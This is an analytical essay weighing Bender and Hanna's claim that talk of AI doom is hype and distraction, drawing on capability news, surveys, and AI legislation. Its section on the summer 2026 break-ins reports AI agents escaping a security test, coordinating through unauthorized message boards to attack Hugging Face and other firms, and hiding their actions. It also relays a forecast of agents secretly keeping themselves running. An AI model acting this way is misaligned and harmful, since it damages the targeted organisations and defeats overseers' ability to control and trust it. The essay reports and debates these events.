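The same results weaken the claim that research is not heading toward general or autonomous capability, but they don't disprove it. A single model can now write software, complete some freelance projects and contribute to mathematics, and agents work for long periods without a person directing each step. If "general" and "autonomous" mean only this, research has already made some progress toward both. But many doomers and boosters mean superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

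The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan separate these two meanings in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defense of the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so they disagree with the claim that the systems don't work. But they argue that how soon the effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

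They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results someone can verify and open-ended ones. This may be because models are trained with reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. A program can check much mathematics and software, but not whether a researcher has picked the most important finding. That would explain how models could resolve famous conjectures in the same autumn that they disappointed Epoch. If engineers can't find a way to train judgment, AI progress may stop well short of what doomers fear. If AI systems learn to do AI research well, they might find a way themselves. Nobody has shown which will happen, and Bender and Hanna can't show it by arguing from definitions.

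Kapoor and his colleagues offer a way to criticize both camps without calling the technology weak. They propose reforming institutions and making society better able to withstand AI's harms, and both would make sense whether or not superintelligence arrives.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The extinction scenarios also need evidence that AI systems will act against their users' wishes, which proving theorems doesn't provide. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, began when agents escaped the company's control during a security test. Other cases then emerged. Anthropic's agents had broken into four companies and Meta's into one. OpenAI later acknowledged intrusions at a German wiki and at RubyGems, a repository of software code, though it called its agents' actions at RubyGems "benign". In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) compares the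 cases that followed Hugging Face to cockroaches, because a person who sees one can expect more.

In late August, the evaluators at METR published a much fuller account of the Hugging Face case. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through unauthorized message boards and tried to cover up what they were doing. Roughly 700 took part in the attacks, according to *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026).

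Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with earlier incidents this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the earlier incidents, single agents had cheated on tests. In this one, a large group cooperated on long projects, and some agents sacrificed their own chances of success to help the rest. Cotra fears that after another jump of this size, agents might secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of it within six months. Meanwhile, the company would be handing them more of its work, including building their successors. She is forecasting only the first step of a takeover within six months. Her 50 percent figure is also only an impression, since nobody knows how much further AI would have to advance to take over.

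Salvaggio read the same reports and blamed the company, calling what happened "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards for the test and was not watching while it ran. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved and that may have been impossible, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Salvaggio adds that "1,200 agents" mostly means one model running many times, so the same mistake can occur a thousand times.

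Salvaggio's essay does not fully dispel the idea that OpenAI's models had "escaped containment", though Bender and colleagues recommend it for doing so. He describes the models getting out and grants that nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. He objects to the word "rogue" because it suggests a mind in revolt and excuses the company.

Bender and Hanna themselves responded in their podcast episode of August 3, more than three weeks before METR showed how large the operation had been. Sam Altman had said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Riemer and Peter (2026) report in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. The singularity is the supposed moment when AI begins to improve beyond human understanding or control. The hosts mocked the boosters for imagining "mathy maths combusting into consciousness".

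Bentham's Bulldog also objects that an AI steering toward a goal can be dangerous without feeling anything, whereas the book describes the doomers' scenario as one in which machines become "sentient" enough to have their own preferences. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, explains the break-in without appealing to consciousness. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, he says that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless somebody has trained them not to. In Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar point with a comparison to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He also thinks that OpenAI turned a major security failure into publicity.

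So the failure was OpenAI's, but the agents still did something nobody had asked for. Many doomers expect companies to make the kind of bad decisions Salvaggio lists, so the list doesn't reassure them. Cappos points out that competition gives companies little reason to impose controls voluntarily. The disagreement is about whether ordinary precautions, such as better monitoring and a properly sealed test, will keep working as the agents improve. If they will, the break-ins were industrial accidents, and companies can prevent more of them by taking those precautions.

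Bender and Hanna hold that doomers make an extraordinary claim and owe extraordinary evidence for it. Doomers don't have that evidence. In July the agents were trying to get a better test score, and in Scientific American the security researcher Alan Woodward denies that they really ran amok. To cause human extinction, agents would have to hold on to power against people determined to stop them and find the means to kill on an enormous scale. It is fair to call the evidence for all of that thin, but no longer nonexistent, because large numbers of agents have now worked together against their developer's intentions and tried to hide it.

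## The claim that talk of doom sells AI and distracts from present harms

Bender and Hanna also object that talk of catastrophe advertises AI and draws public attention away from people whom AI products are already hurting. Both objections could hold even if AI is powerful, because an accurate warning could still help a company raise money or take up time that legislators might have spent on something else.

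Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from pairing doomers with boosters. Once listeners accept that someone who predicts extinction is praising the same product as someone who predicts a cure for cancer, they can stop weighing the warning and ask who profits from it. The pairing also changes where Bender and Hanna stand. Newspapers tend to arrange opinions about AI on a line from hope to fear, and two such fierce critics of the industry would seem to belong at the fearful end, beside people whose fears they consider fantasy. By treating both ends as one position, they place themselves off that line. They would still have a place on a line from "AI is feeble" to "AI is very powerful", near the feeble end and far from most doomers and boosters.

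### The senator's question

*The AI Con* opens with a Senate forum from late 2023, the eighth in a series on AI held by Charles Schumer, then the majority leader. His guests included Yoshua Bengio and a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as OpenAI's "Head of Preparedness" and people from civil rights groups and venture capital firms. Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom) and p(hope). The estimates of p(doom) ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

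Bender and Hanna respond that for some citizens of Detroit the probability of doom is already very high. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Facial recognition software had searched 49 million photos and matched his driver's license picture to a frame from a video of a theft. The detectives admitted their mistake only after Williams held the frame next to his face. In February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because a facial recognition system had matched her to footage of a car thief who was not visibly pregnant. They held her for eleven hours, and she began to have contractions. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most people in the known cases of false matches.

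The passage is effective because it replaces a number nobody can check with two named people. It shows that p(doom) leaves out a great deal of harm. But the arrests don't make extinction any less likely, and the talk of extinction that Bender and Hanna criticize didn't cause them, since both arrests came before Schumer's forum and the open letters of 2023.

The police trusted software too much. Bender and Hanna find a similar pattern in several other cases, in which someone oversells a system, people rely on it, and somebody gets hurt. In one, a lawyer cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (Branko Marcetic, Jacobin, 2026) extends the point to war and health care, where overstated claims about AI have encouraged people to use it before it is ready. Warnings fit this pattern less well than promises do. A detective who thought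 the software was dangerous would presumably check its results, unless the warnings had convinced him that it was too capable to be wrong.

### Danger as a selling point

Bender made the sales claim to Marketplace in 2023, when she said that a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that OpenAI needn't worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". The article compares this with an earlier alarm about Facebook. Critics feared that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used the site to swing the 2016 election, and the journalist Joseph Bernstein observed that their alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch to advertisers, who want to buy ads that change minds.

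Bender and Hanna go further and accuse particular signatories of running the con. In a passage that Religion News Service quotes, they call the systems' supposed danger "a splashy way to hype their power". They say Elon Musk and Sam Altman want investment in their own AI ventures, and Malo Bourgon wants funding for his research center. Bourgon is the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI. If he exaggerates the danger to attract donors, he is advertising his institute, and their money goes toward stopping the product that Musk and Altman want to build.

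Bender and Hanna's definition of hype doesn't require bad motives, and neither does Richard Seymour's argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Seymour grants that the Anthropic insiders who issued warnings that month believed what they said. He still calls the warnings criti-hype, because they justify building powerful AI on the grounds that worse people will build it if conscientious people don't. He notes that fears of this kind were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

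That history is better evidence than any guess about motives, since fear of AI did help to create a company that builds it. But that fear moved founders and early backers, and there is much less evidence that it moves customers or later investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that companies like Anthropic issue warnings and then take in tens of billions of dollars, but their investors may simply like the products. The essay for Religion News Service describes a Super Bowl commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, killing him in various ways. Amazon evidently thought this would help to sell Alexa+, but the joke depends on viewers not believing that the danger is real.

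In a philosophical analysis, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that warnings of doom had increased investment in AI and found none. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the faster development that followed made people worry. They add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down risks. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. Still, the ChatGPT explanation is plausible, and people who say talk of doom sells AI have not ruled it out. They could test their claim by describing the same company to investors with and without a warning.

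### Whether one fear drives out another

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which cites Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article as a source of the claim. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

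One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

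The table shows how the extinction headlines affected ratings of present harms. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could produce such a difference, corrected for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Study | Rating of present harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
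| 2 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, the changes would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The only clear effect is positive. In the first study, people who had read about extinction thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms too. In the third study, every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

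The experiments also bear on the sales claim. The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. So warnings can make AI seem more powerful, as Bender and Hanna say. But few customers want AI for its power to cause a catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi did not ask participants whether they wanted to buy AI or invest in it.

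Surveys like these are not very good at detecting distraction. A person who hasn't thought about wrongful arrests all year will still call them serious when a researcher asks. In the third study, everyone rated existential risks, present harms and benefits together, which would have reminded people of whatever the headlines had pushed out of their minds. Five headlines are also very little compared with years of news coverage. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than Emma Hoes does in a University of Zurich press release, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

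The participants were also members of the public, who can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of losing their jobs. The experiments can't show how a Senate committee uses its limited time or how a foundation uses its limited money.

### Bills and committee time

Bender and Hanna have complained since 2023 that talk of doom takes up legislators' time. *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (Bender and Hanna, 2023) discussed an "alarmist fixation" on p(doom) alongside overdue laws on data privacy. But Bender has also supplied evidence against the complaint. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), she answered Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that the Senate had held no serious discussion of extinction by saying that Schumer had held nine forums and devoted one entirely to that subject. She evidently thought one was too many,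 but one in nine is a modest share. When the forums led to a plan for legislation, *Senate Dot Roadmap Dot Final Dot No Really Dot Docx* (Bender and Hanna, 2024) called them "industry-centric", which is a complaint about who attended.

Swoboda and colleagues cite politicians' actions as evidence against the distraction argument. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they allow that some trade-offs are possible, because cleaning biased training data, for instance, may do little to prevent extinction.

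Hanna draws the opposite lesson from SB 1047, saying on the podcast that the bill, though it failed, "foreclosed a lot of other policy" on discrimination, labor protections and transparency about data. She and Swoboda's group could both be right, since a legislature can pass a deepfake bill and still run out of time for one on discrimination. Settling the matter would require finding out why particular bills failed. Hanna named no such bills, and we can't tell from a list of signed bills what else legislators would have passed.

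Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 should worry Bender and Hanna. He said that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked the risks of smaller, specialized models. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also argued that AI's current problems deserve full attention. If talk of extinction is suspect because executives find it useful, so is the distraction claim, which a company can use to resist rules about future dangers without accepting any rules about present ones.

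### From Sanders to Coxon

By late 2025, some campaigners had concluded that warning of extinction was a poor way to get people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that extinction warnings had not produced lasting public pressure. Concern rose more when messages dealt with everyday matters such as jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, extinction warnings were also a fairly weak distraction from present harms.

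In late April 2026, Sanders nevertheless hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI". He compared the technology to a runaway train with no brakes. His guests included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who welcomed what he called a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centers and labor only in passing. But a few weeks earlier, Sanders had also held a press conference with unions of nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers. Maréchal, who attended, thought it was "really on point" apart from some doomer phrases in his opening remarks.

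Maréchal also said that she hears progressives in Washington suggest working with the doomers as a compromise, because the same policies would reduce both kinds of harm. She called this impossible because, in her view, the extinction risk is made up. Her conclusion doesn't follow, since a policy meant to prevent an imaginary harm can also prevent a real one. Whether the compromise works depends on the law. Independent testing before release might catch many kinds of fault, while a limit on the size of the largest models would not have helped Robert Williams.

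On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Tenbarge (2026) was skeptical in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, and noted reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most.

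Two magazines of the American left then published opposing views. In The Nation on September 14, Futrelle argued that the resignation and that summer's break-ins by AI agents justified fear and aggressive regulation. Two days later in Jacobin, Seymour called the extinction scenario a fantasy. He argued that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that the doomers start by describing its behavior as if it had goals and end up treating those goals as real causes. His warning about language is fair, but a system without goals can still do harm, as a faulty thermostat does when it overheats a house.

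Coxon is a poor example of someone using talk of doom to sell AI, because he left the company, attacked both it and its main competitor, and, as Futrelle reports, set off new demands for action in Washington. The thread may still have impressed some investors, but they would also have had to consider the prospect of stricter rules. Hubinger fits Seymour's account better, because he described a terrible danger and said that his employer was working to prevent it.

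On September 17, Bender and colleagues published their reading list for people frightened by the news. They put "whistleblower" in quotation marks and wrote that policymakers were falling for "ultimately the narrative of Big Tech". The quotation marks are partly justified, because the most alarming part of Coxon's thread was a prediction, and Anthropic's leaders had been making similar ones in public. But attributing the narrative to Big Tech ignores the powerful people in the industry who reject it, such as Clegg and Marc Andreessen.

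Other critics made the same argument that autumn. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, described AI doom as a story that the industry had imposed, and Serazio (2026) made the sales claim in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* warns that the left has mostly refused to engage seriously with the technology and has ceded the debate to the right.

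*Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported in October that Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry. After the midterm elections, a party group began looking for ways to answer voters' concerns, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Bender and Hanna responded with *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in which they accused leading Democrats of courting "AI safety" grifters. The episode notes link to a report on the Democrats' discussions of AI safety, and to another in which critics call a permitting bill in Congress a "massive giveaway" to the data center industry. A party that talked about extinction while helping companies build data centers over local objections would be a good example of distraction, but the two reports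 could also describe separate decisions. Connecting them would require evidence that the safety talk helped the bill advance.

### Power instead of accuracy

In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Ben Green define AI hype as speculative stories that make AI seem transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. They object to hype because it leads to "AI entrenchment": the industry gathers power and resources, AI spreads quickly through one sector after another, and the public has no say in where it goes. They think other critics have misidentified the harm, since most, they write, object that the stories are inaccurate and want to teach people more about the technology. To counter entrenchment, they recommend contesting hype by undermining the legitimacy of the people who spread it and organizing for other uses of the technology.

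Bender and Hanna share these concerns. They write of "robber barons", and Hanna complained that Tegmark worries about an imaginary machine instead of the companies' growing power. But their definition of hype depends on exaggeration, and their book mostly tries to teach readers to spot it. If they made Green's argument instead, they would no longer need to argue that AI is weak, since powerful AI in a few companies' hands is more worrying than a feeble product. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* already makes roughly this argument, objecting to the power of private AI companies whether or not extinction is likely.

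If Bender and Hanna defined hype as whatever entrenches the industry, however, they could no longer treat doomers and boosters as two sides of one coin. An executive who warns of disaster while building the technology may be guilty of hype in this sense, but a campaigner who wants a treaty to stop him is trying to do the opposite. Bender and Hanna would have to judge doomers by what they ask for, and some would turn out to be allies. They would also have less to offer the readers of their September list, who wanted to know whether AI is going to kill them. An account of who profits from that fear can't answer the question. Bender and Hanna's reassurance rests on their view that the evidence is thin or nonexistent, which is a claim about whether the warnings are accurate.
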